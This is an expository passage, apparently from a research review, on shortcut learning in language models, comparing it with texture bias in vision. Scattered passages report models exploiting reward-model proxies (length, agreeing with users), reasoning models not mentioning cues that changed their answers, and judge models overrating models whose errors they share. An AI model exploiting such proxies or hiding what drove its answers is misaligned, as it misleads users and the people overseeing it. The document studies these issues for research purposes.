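### How pretraining helped, and what it needed

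Later pretrained models scored much better on HANS. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) worked out why in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned each model on MNLI. The HANS scores below cover both halves of the test, so a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50%.

| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
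| BERT-base, without pretraining | none | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

RoBERTa, which was pretrained on ten times as much text as BERT, scored 11.6 points higher at the base size and 5.7 points higher at the large size. Its training recipe also differs from BERT's in other ways, so the extra text may not account for the whole gain. Tripling the size of the network added 8.9 points for BERT and 3.0 for RoBERTa.

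Longer fine-tuning helped too. An earlier study had measured BERT-base's accuracy on HANS at 53.8%, and Tu and colleagues raised it to 62.5% by fine-tuning for up to 20 passes through MNLI. Accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three passes, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when MNLI accuracy levelled off would therefore have produced a model that relied more on the shortcut.

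The most informative experiment removed counterexamples from the training data. Tu and colleagues found 727 MNLI pairs with complete word overlap and no entailment, about 0.2% of the training set. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, so their criteria must have differed. Tu and colleagues then removed increasing numbers of non-entailment pairs, starting with those that had the most overlap. With 6.4% removed, most pretrained models did no better on HANS than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the rest.

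So these models still relied on the overlap rule after pretraining, but pretraining let them learn from a handful of exceptions that models without pretraining couldn't use. This fits the results of Warstadt and colleagues well, except that RoBERTa-base sometimes preferred grammar even without seeing any exceptions. Entailment may be harder, because it depends on meaning and world knowledge as well as grammar.

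Some exceptions are also harder to learn from. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the models to recognize paraphrases, using pairs of questions from Quora. In that data, two questions with the same words nearly always mean the same thing. The test set, PAWS, has pairs where they don't, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. The pretrained models scored between 36% and 43%, about the same as a model without pretraining (41%). The Quora data contains only 247 such exceptions, and the PAWS sentences are more than twice as long as those in HANS. When the researchers trained the models directly on examples like those in each test, the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS.

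Narrow datasets still contain shortcuts that models trained on them can use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a small model trained on SNLI, MNLI's predecessor. The model got 61.6% right without seeing the premise, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 89.4% with both sentences. The wording of the hypothesis is therefore enough to predict many of the labels, but this doesn't prove that the model with both sentences relied on that shortcut.

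Changing the input doesn't necessarily help either. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes models trained on MNLI with each sentence replaced by a graph of its meaning. These models favoured "entailment" on HANS even more than models given the text, possibly because they relied on overlap between the graphs, which would be the same shortcut in another form.

### Do models that answer from a prompt still use overlap?

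Large models can now do inference tasks from written instructions, without fine-tuning on MNLI. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, 2024) tested eight of these models on HANS pairs. They used prompts with and without three worked examples from MNLI, and prompts that asked the model to reason step by step. The table gives accuracy on the pairs where the overlap rule is wrong.

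| Model and prompt | Any words | Run of words | Phrase or clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 100% | 61% | 94% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 40% | 46% | 25% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 42% | 6% | 1% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 41% | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion, three examples | 75% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion, three examples | 49% | 12% | 12% |
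| Llama 2, 70 billion, three examples | 4% | 3% | 2% |

GPT-4 was not misled by the simplest version of the rule, on which BERT had scored far below chance. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4's scores on the two halves of HANS average about 90%, compared with 77.1% for RoBERTa-large. But RoBERTa-large scored higher on ordinary MNLI pairs, with 89.1% to GPT-4's 85.6%.

GPT-4 shows the same reversal on paraphrases. It scored 73.7% on ordinary Quora pairs, far below the roughly 91% that most of the fine-tuned models scored, but it scored 64.2% on PAWS, where none of the fine-tuned models had passed 43%. We would expect this if fine-tuning on a narrow dataset teaches the shortcut. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because GPT-4 is also far larger and had instruction tuning, a later stage of training on requests and good responses. HANS had also been public for years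 and may have been in GPT-4's training data.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts unless they reason step by step. Their Llama 2 results support this only when the prompt includes examples, in which case accuracy falls sharply as the model grows. Without examples, the 13-billion-parameter model was the worst and the 70-billion-parameter model the best on two of the three versions. When given examples, the 70-billion model still got 57.8% on ordinary pairs, where always giving the same answer would get about a third, so the fall in its accuracy isn't just due to always answering "entailment". It seems to have picked up a bias from the examples, which came from MNLI.

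Step-by-step reasoning helped in most cases, but it lowered GPT-4's accuracy on runs of words from 74% to 61%. Reasoning can also restate the shortcut. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini Pro wrote an analysis that treated "The professor recommended the bankers" as the same claim.

Other alterations lowered accuracy more. When Yuan and colleagues added an irrelevant truth such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and it answered "contradiction" more often. Negation words are known to predict the "contradiction" label in these datasets. But padding without negation, such as "red is red" repeated five times, also lowered GPT-4's accuracy, to 67.4%, so the oddness of the text probably caused some of the drop.

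Nobody seems to have published HANS scores for models from 2025 or 2026. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a related test, with invalid arguments of the form "if A then B; B; therefore A". GPT-4o correctly rejected only 30% of one set of these arguments, but 95% when given worked examples and 85% with step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rejected 3%, which changed to 2% with worked examples and 30% with step-by-step reasoning. These arguments test logical form rather than word overlap, but the error is similar, since the model accepts a conclusion that only appears to follow. Examples helped GPT-4o on this test but sharply lowered Llama 2's scores on HANS, so their effect depends on the model and on what the examples show.

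The 2026 review *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* reports that language models are still much worse than people at inference across varied subjects. Some of its evidence comes from older tests of BERT and RoBERTa, which can't show how well current models perform.

### Shortcuts picked up from a prompt

A prompt with a few worked examples is a small training set, and several rules can fit it. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted a shortcut in such prompts. They gave a model four reviews labelled positive or negative, and added a word such as "movie" to the end of the reviews with one of the labels. They then tested the model on reviews with the other label that ended in the same word, which a model relying on meaning would ignore.

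The test covered GPT-2 and OPT, two families of models trained only to predict the next word. The planted sentence was "This is a shortcut." The table averages the published results for OPT over three sets of reviews and one set of offensive posts.

| Size of OPT model | Ordinary accuracy | Loss from planted word | Loss from planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84% | 9 points | 30 points |
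| 2.7 billion | 83% | 5 points | 31 points |
| 6.7 billion | 87% | 9 points | 30 points |
| 13 billion | 90% | 19 points | 33 points |

Tang and colleagues report that larger models are more prone to these shortcuts. By these averages, the trend comes almost entirely from the 13-billion-parameter model with the planted word. Size made little difference with the sentence. The large GPT-2 model also lost much more performance than the small one with the planted word, but the small one was already guessing and had little to lose. It is safer to conclude that a tenfold increase in size didn't make OPT less vulnerable.

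The planted text lowered accuracy because the models used it to predict the label, not because it confused them. When it appeared in the examples but not in the test reviews, accuracy changed by only a few points. Marking just one example out of eight lowered accuracy more than marking four. Rewriting the examples in biblical or Shakespearean English also worked as a shortcut.

The larger model isn't obviously wrong to use the planted word. Nothing in the four reviews shows that the last word is irrelevant, just as nothing in the pictures of stars and moons showed that position was. A model that learns more from a prompt will also learn more from the accidental patterns in it. People ignore the planted word because they already know what a review is for, and a larger model has had every chance to learn that too.

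A later paper, *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), looks for the same weakness in training after pretraining. It varies the share of training examples that contain a misleading cue, for Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. On one instruction-following task, size had no consistent effect across training methods. When the models learned from pairs of better and worse answers, raising the share from 10% to 90% lowered their scores by 1.6, 3.2 and 4.2 points respectively, so the larger models again lost more. When they learned by copying good answers, the three models scored within 2.4 points of one another at the 90% level, and with a third method the smallest model scored highest.

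Reasoning training seems to have made shortcuts from prompts easier to see. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, a 2025 study, adds cues to questions, such as a professor's opinion or a black square beside an answer, and looks at the cases where the cue changed the model's answer. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the professor's opinion in 59% of those cases and the black square in 25%, compared with 7% and 1% for DeepSeek-V3. Both systems build on the same pretrained model, so reasoning training is probably the main reason for the difference. R1 still often didn't mention the cue, and these percentages don't show whether cues changed R1's answers less often than V3's.

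### Errors that come from predicting the next word

All the shortcuts so far came from a small set of labelled examples. Pretraining could also produce a shortcut, and McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted one in *Embers of Autoregression*. A model trained to predict the next word in internet text learns which text is probable, so it should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where the answer doesn't depend on probability.

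Decoding a cipher is such a task. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a coded message has exactly one solution. Bayes' rule shows how probability can interfere anyway. For a coded message $x$ and a possible solution $y$,

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

With perfect decoding, $p(x \mid y)$ is zero for every wrong solution, so it doesn't matter how common a solution is. But suppose a model decodes imperfectly, and its estimate of $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the code given the word, is only three times as high for the right word as for a wrong one. If the wrong word is ten times as common in ordinary text, the model will rate it more probable than the right word by ten to three.

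GPT-4 behaved much as this predicts:

| Task | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 51% (probable answer) | 13% (improbable answer) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (probable answer) | 53% (improbable answer) |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (common variant) | 23% (rare variant) |
| Encode a message in a shift cipher | 21% (probable message) | 11% (improbable message) |

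A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is over 100 times as common on the internet as one that shifts each letter by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was shifted by 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answers were often fluent, as this one was.

Favouring probable text is also a shortcut, but narrow supervision can't be the cause, because internet text is one of the broadest training sets. These results are the best evidence that broad training produces its own shortcuts, although McCoy and colleagues did not examine the effect of instruction tuning, which GPT-4 had also received.

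A year later, the same group repeated part of the study on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). The model was much better overall and had nearly closed the gap between common and rare tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. A gap reappeared on harder versions of the tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse.

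The probability of the answer still strongly affected o1-preview's accuracy. On shift ciphers, accuracy ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable, a difference of 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. The model also produced more hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable. Reasoning training is the obvious explanation for the general improvement, but OpenAI hasn't published the details of how o1 works, and o1 may differ from GPT-4 in other ways.

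Tests from 2025 suggest that later reasoning models still rely on probable text. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 solved a shift-cipher decoding task by writing out each letter, but it repeatedly expressed doubt about its answer because the output "does not make sense in English". Its performance was also inconsistent across cipher tasks. In *CipherBank* (2025), all the models, including R1, made many mistakes with names on two of the harder ciphers. Names are difficult to guess from the surrounding words, so a model that relies on probable text should fail on them, though the error counts alone can't rule out other causes.

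McCoy and colleagues suggested having a model write and run a short program instead of decoding a cipher word by word. This would avoid the shortcut on tasks with an exact procedure, but it wouldn't help with judgements that nobody can write a program for.

Pretraining text also contains accidental associations between facts, and some researchers trace reasoning errors to these. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) treats pretraining as their source, and *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) links them to confident false statements that persist in larger models. Models can also rely on familiarity with particular problems. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which models did better on public maths problems than on equivalent unpublished ones, with the largest gaps in the models most likely to reproduce their training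 examples. More pretraining could make this worse, because a larger corpus is more likely to contain the test problems.

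## Which parts of the vision findings carry over to language models?

Narrow supervision leads vision models to learn shortcuts, and the same is plausibly true of language models trained on people's preferences, although raters may share some of those shortcuts. Language models also give many of the same wrong answers, and more accurate models share more of them. It is harder to tell whether their errors resemble people's, because the models learned from text that people wrote and because there are few good records of people's errors, especially for judgements about harm or honesty.

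### The argument from texture bias

Most of the dispute appears in Zack M. Davis's 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, on the forum LessWrong, and in its comments. The essay is about adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier confidently give the wrong label. Davis asks whether these examples show that networks can't learn human concepts, or only that researchers hadn't yet trained the networks well enough.

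In a 2018 exchange with fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected whatever a network learns from human labels to contain "weird squiggles", meaning inputs that look ordinary but get the wrong answer. He thought more computing power would not remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data.

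Davis leans towards Christiano's view, mainly because of an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They trained classifiers adversarially and then searched for image changes that still fooled the classifiers. These changes were less than a quarter the size of the typical difference between two ImageNet photographs, but they also changed what people reported seeing. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The classifiers therefore seem to have learned something close to the features that people use.

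In the comments, Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, draws the opposite lesson. He argues that networks put too much weight on fine detail and answer confidently even when fine detail and overall shape point to different categories, as happens in the cue-conflict experiment. He suspects that adversarial training only reduces the symptoms without fixing their cause, and he worries more about whether AI systems will extend human values correctly to new situations.

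Applied to language models, the argument has four steps:

1. A network that labels photographs correctly may go by texture where people go by shape.
2. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't reveal this, because both rules give the same answers there.
3. Language models also learn from examples what counts as harmful or honest, and several rules may fit those examples.
4. A language model may therefore have learned only a proxy for harm or honesty, which matches the human concept in familiar cases and departs from it in unfamiliar ones.

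The second step is well supported. Davis describes an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on a million points to tell which of two spheres, one inside the other, each point lay on. The network made no errors on ten million new points, but its learned boundary was an ellipsoid that cut through the spheres in most directions, so there had to be other points it would misclassify.

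The third step is less certain. Texture bias shows that a network can learn the wrong rule from labels, but not how often this happens with other concepts or other kinds of training.

A rare mistake matters more when an AI system searches for actions that score well. Suppose a model scores actions and greatly overrates one in a million. A randomly chosen action will almost never be one of these, but a search through ten million actions will find about ten. If the model scores them above all the good ones, the search will pick one. Davis makes the same point without numbers. A model can judge nearly all natural inputs correctly and still be unsafe as the target of a large search.

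### Two replies

One commenter replied to Wei Dai that the emphasis on fine detail disappears at scale and seems specific to CNNs. The discussion then turned to ViT-22B and its high shape bias. The general argument is that texture bias came from narrow supervision, in which models trained on one labelled task with photographs where relying on texture works well, and that it fades when the training data are broader. Language models learn from very broad data, so the texture bias of early image classifiers gives little reason to expect language models to rely on crude proxies.

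Davis reports a related argument from Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk. Image generators produce faces with nostrils even though nobody gave them a list of facial features, so broad training can evidently capture a complicated concept without omitting parts of it.

Another comment pointed out a weakness in the reply. Researchers were changing architectures and training methods to raise shape bias while they also increased scale, so ViT-22B's score doesn't show that scale was the cause. The vision evidence supports this objection. CLIP's ResNet-50 learned from varied web images and still relied mostly on texture, while Hermann and colleagues made an ordinary ResNet-50 favour shape without any new photographs. Broader data are therefore neither always sufficient nor always necessary for shape bias.

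According to the same comment, image models took about a decade to get this far after researchers first noticed adversarial examples, and if the first very powerful AI systems learn slightly wrong values, a correction ten years later may not help.

A third position is that shape bias has risen but models' errors have not become humanlike. Athreya and Malladi defend a version of this in their study of silhouettes, as do Li, Klein and colleagues in their work on LAION-C. ViT-22B fits this position well, since its shape bias is close to a child's but its error consistency with people (kappa) is far below the human ceiling.

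Even the defender of scaling in the LessWrong discussion agreed that networks make different mistakes from people because they have a different inductive bias, meaning a tendency to prefer some rules over others when several fit the data. The commenter expected the mistakes to become more alike as models grow. When asked about unfamiliar inputs, the commenter said that neither networks nor people's visual systems generalise very well to them, and that people cope by experimenting, reflecting and telling one another what they have learned. If so, vision experiments may not test the human abilities that matter most for handling unfamiliar inputs.

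### Preference labels as narrow supervision

Reward models are the closest counterpart in language to a classifier trained on ImageNet labels. To train a chatbot, a company typically asks people to compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. With $r_w$ as the score of the preferred answer and $r_l$ as the score of the other, the usual loss is

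$$\ell = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the reward model assigns to the rater's choice. If that choice scores 2 and the alternative scores 1, the probability is about 0.73, and training increases it.

A preference label records which answer was preferred but not why, just as the label "tench" doesn't identify which pixels show the fish. If careful answers tend to be longer, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length. Rewarding headings and lists could also lower the loss, as could rewarding agreement with the user, since users are often right.

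Chatbot training can then break the link that made the rule work, because a chatbot can lengthen an answer, add headings or agree with a false claim without improving the answer. An ImageNet network can keep receiving photographs in which texture predicts the label. Chatbot training, however, searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, so the reward model's situation is closer to that of a classifier given adversarial examples.

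Language models that judge other models' answers provide related evidence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) lists, in its review of earlier work, preferences for wordy answers and for options in certain positions. AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that relies on such a judge, has a version that corrects for length. But a prompted judge differs from a reward model trained on a limited set of comparisons, so its preference for length doesn't show that narrow preference data are the cause.

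Goel and colleagues add that human annotators sometimes have the same biases, which complicates the comparison with vision. The people who labelled ImageNet didn't call a cat an elephant because of its skin texture, so the network's reliance on texture didn't come from them. But if raters prefer answers for their length, a reward model that favours length has correctly learned the pattern in its labels.

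The remedy for a reward model's length bias depends on the cause. If length merely correlates with quality in the comparisons, adding pairs in which the shorter answer is better should help. Reward models usually start from pretrained language models, and such models could learn from a few hundred exceptions in the inference experiments. But if raters reward length itself, more comparisons from the same raters will only reinforce that preference. A larger reward model has no obvious advantage in that case, because it should learn the raters' habits at least as well as a smaller one.

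Researchers could tell the two cases apart with a cue-conflict test that pairs short correct answers with long wrong ones. They would compare the reward model's choices with those of raters who had time to check the facts and those of raters in a hurry. The vision results predict that a preference for length can arise, but only direct tests like this can show how strong it is in a given reward model and whether broader data reduce it.

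Adversarial training, which raised both shape bias and kappa in vision, is also harder to apply to language models. Wei Dai points out that it needs a limit on what the adversary may change and a correct label for every changed input. Researchers can assume that a tiny change to a photograph leaves its label the same, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its label. Asking people to label each new case would be slow and expensive, and Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that people's judgements also have weak points.

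### Do language models share one another's mistakes?

Goel and colleagues adapted error consistency to multiple-choice questions so that different wrong answers no longer count as agreement. Their version also uses the probability a model gives to each option. For two models, observed agreement is

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

where $D$ is the set of questions and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$. This is how often the models would agree if each picked its answers at random according to its own probabilities. Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities they give to the right option. If every question has $k$ options, the agreement expected by chance is

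$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

The final score combines observed and chance agreement in the same way as kappa. If two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If they agree 64% of the time, the score is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models from a public leaderboard, using two collections of hard questions, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made clearly more similar errors on both collections. The grouping makes this result more convincing because models in the same group have fairly similar accuracies, so differences in accuracy can't limit their similarity scores much.

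Using probabilities causes a different problem, because two identical models score 0 if they give every option the same probability. If more capable models are also more confident, their score could rise for that reason alone. But Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other measures, and a second study found the same pattern using only the models' chosen answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions from one leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if models picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

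Models from the same company agreed more, but that doesn't explain why more accurate models agree more. Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will agree 60% of the time when both are wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction is 74%.

Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may prefer options that are nearly right. If the answer key is wrong, several models that give the correct answer would also be counted as sharing an error. Goel and colleagues checked whether difficult questions explain the trend and found only slightly more similarity on them. They also found a stronger trend among models trained to follow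 instructions.

These numbers don't show that language models err differently from people. If a question offers a popular misconception as an answer, people may choose it too, and the leaderboards include no human answers for comparison. An experiment by Wenger and Kenett, which Kim and colleagues cite, gives more direct evidence. On creative tasks, language models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did. This resembles the finding that early image networks agreed with one another more than people did, but creative tasks have no wrong answers.

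Shared errors matter in practice when one model grades another, because the judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that every judge they tested on HELM overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

The task in their third dataset is closer to an evaluative judgement. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the residuals between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the fitted correlation was .65.

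This number is hard to interpret, because any quirk in the human rating enters both models' errors. Suppose two models and one person each rate a résumé with independent random errors. If the models' errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and the person's have variance $\tau^2$, the correlation will be

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

With equal variances, this correlation is .5 even though the models share no errors. The models may well make similar mistakes about résumés, but with a single human rating as the standard, part of the correlation could come from errors in that rating.

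### Do language models make people's mistakes?

Researchers have compared language models with people most directly on logic problems. People reason better when a problem's content supports the correct conclusion, which psychologists call a content effect. In one classic experiment, people accepted about 90% of invalid arguments whose conclusions were believable. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new problems for *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) and gave them to people and to several language models, including Chinchilla and, in a later revision, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

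In the simplest task, people and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". Both did well, and content made little difference to accuracy. The second task was to judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. For example, it is invalid to argue that all students read and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. People are much more likely to accept an argument of the same invalid form when it ends with "some students write essays". Both people and models tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable.

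Even among problems of the same type, the ones people found hard tended to be hard for the models too, and the models were less confident where people took longer to answer. The statistics show that this relation exists but don't measure how strong it is, and they include no human ceiling like the one in vision.

The third task, the Wason selection task, gave a different result. In one example, the rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the task is to choose the two that could prove the rule false. The right choice is D and 7, but people often choose D and 3, the cards the rule mentions. Realistic rules, such as one about the legal drinking age, helped the models and the people who took longer to answer.

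But when the models were wrong, they made fewer of these matching errors than people did, and more often picked a card like the F, which can't test the rule. This looks like the vision result, in that the effect of content is humanlike but the errors are less so. The finding depends on how the models are scored, though. When Lampinen and colleagues used uncorrected probabilities, some of the models' errors came closer to people's.

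More recent models show a much weaker content effect on syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares accuracy on problems where logic and belief agree with accuracy on problems where they conflict.

| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 62.0% | 41.2% |
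| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, 80 billion | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Of the 14 models in the study, 12 did better when logic and belief agreed, and the average gap across all 14 was 10.8 points. The gap nearly vanishes in the best models, but it doesn't shrink steadily with size. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, it is 21, 47, 13 and 32 points. GPT-OSS-20B has almost no gap, with far fewer parameters than the largest Llama. Differences in training therefore probably matter more than size, although a model that gets nearly everything right can show only a small gap. Harder problems might bring the gap back, as they did with o1-preview's weakness on rare tasks.

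Here, better models became less like people because they stopped making a mistake that people make. Errors unlike people's can be a sign of a bad proxy, but they can also mean that a model follows the intended rule more reliably than people do.

Other work suggests that the tendency extends beyond syllogisms and is linked to how the models work internally. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites evidence of content effects across several rules of propositional logic. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites an analysis of models' internal workings that found reasoning mechanisms that were independent of content but entangled with world knowledge. This resembles how the texture-biased networks detected shape but often didn't use it.

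### The same objects as images and as text

If vision findings carried over directly, a model that prefers shape in pictures would also prefer it in descriptions of the same objects. In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. They photographed simple toy objects in different colours, shapes and positions, and described them in phrases such as "a red cube".

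The models learned new categories from a few examples in the prompt, in three kinds of task:

- **One category:** three objects of the same shape and colour share a made-up name, and the model decides whether the name also fits an object that matches only in shape or only in colour.
- **Two categories:** a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", and the model has to name a yellow cube.
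- **Odd one out:** one object differs from the rest in shape and another in colour, and the model picks the one that doesn't belong.

In the examples, either shape or colour could define the category. The score is the share of choices by shape minus the share by colour, so a positive score means a preference for shape.

On average, the models showed a shape bias, which in most cases was stronger with images than with text. In the odd-one-out task, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shape bias was stronger with text. GPT-4o mini's was too, but the difference was not statistically significant.

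The models also chose by shape more often when the description gave shape first ("an object that has shape cube and color red") than when it gave color first. With such descriptions, Claude and GPT-4o mini refused to extend a single category's name to either new object, so word order could not affect their choices in that case.

Relying on word order may be a reasonable way to interpret language. Allen and colleagues suggest that speakers mention what is relevant and sometimes put the most useful word first, so word order carries information about what the speaker had in mind. A photograph shows colour and shape together, so it lacks this information. The study is small and tests colour rather than texture, but it shows that a preference measured on images can weaken or reverse when the same model gets the same facts in words.

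### Where the comparison with vision weakens

A humanlike error is harder to interpret in a language model than in a vision model, because people choose what goes into text and their mistakes go in too. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for content effects in language models. Models may copy bad inferences from people's writing, or they may develop a bias toward believable conclusions independently, because most text describes believable things and expecting such conclusions helps to predict text. A vision model can copy human errors from labels and captions, but not from the pixels of ordinary photographs, so an error it shares with people is better evidence of similar processing if it learned from photographs alone. Lampinen and colleagues propose separating the two explanations by changing the training data and objective and checking whether the bias still appears.

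Blur has no clear counterpart in text either. It probably made models' errors more human because people miss fine detail in a brief glimpse, but readers can see every letter of a short argument. They may lack time, though. Lampinen and colleagues found that people who took longer on the Wason task were more accurate. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds, did better than chance on realistic rules, while most of the others did not.

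For text, the closest equivalent to filtering an image is removing an argument's content. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes a system that translates each statement into a logical formula and uses a theorem prover to check whether the conclusion follows, so the conclusion's believability can't affect the proof. But this would presumably make the answers less like people's, because it removes a cue that people use, whereas blur removes one that they can hardly see.

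Evaluative labels are also more open to dispute than most object labels. One commenter on Davis's essay doubted that the categories people care about have smooth boundaries. For example, a tiny change to a business plan can completely change whether it is profitable. Another replied that there is still a fact about which plans make money, but that it is hard to learn. With harm and honesty, people may disagree about both the facts and what should count as harmful or honest.

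Such disagreement directly affects error consistency. Suppose a test counts the majority view as correct, and each rater independently has a 60% chance of holding it on every question. All raters are 60% accurate, but kappa between any two of them is 0, even if nobody has made a mistake. If the chance is instead 95% on half the questions and 55% on the other half, kappa rises to .21 only because some questions are more disputed than others. A model could match that value by following the majority on the less disputed questions and guessing on the rest, without sharing anyone's reasons.

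Human data are scarcest for evaluative judgement, where they matter most to the argument. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* comes fairly close, with problems about what people ought to do whose content agrees with common sense, contradicts it or is nonsense. But logic determines the right answers, so the problems test whether a conclusion follows from a rule, not whether an action is harmful. The résumé study has human ratings of fit for only 450 pairs, and it compares the models with those ratings without measuring how much people agree with each other.

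A proper comparison would need many people to judge the same cases separately. The cases would have to be ones that people sometimes get wrong at first but agree on after reflection. These data would take much longer to collect than the vision data. If each case took a minute to read and judge, the 1,000 trials per person that Klein and colleagues recommend would take nearly 17 hours.
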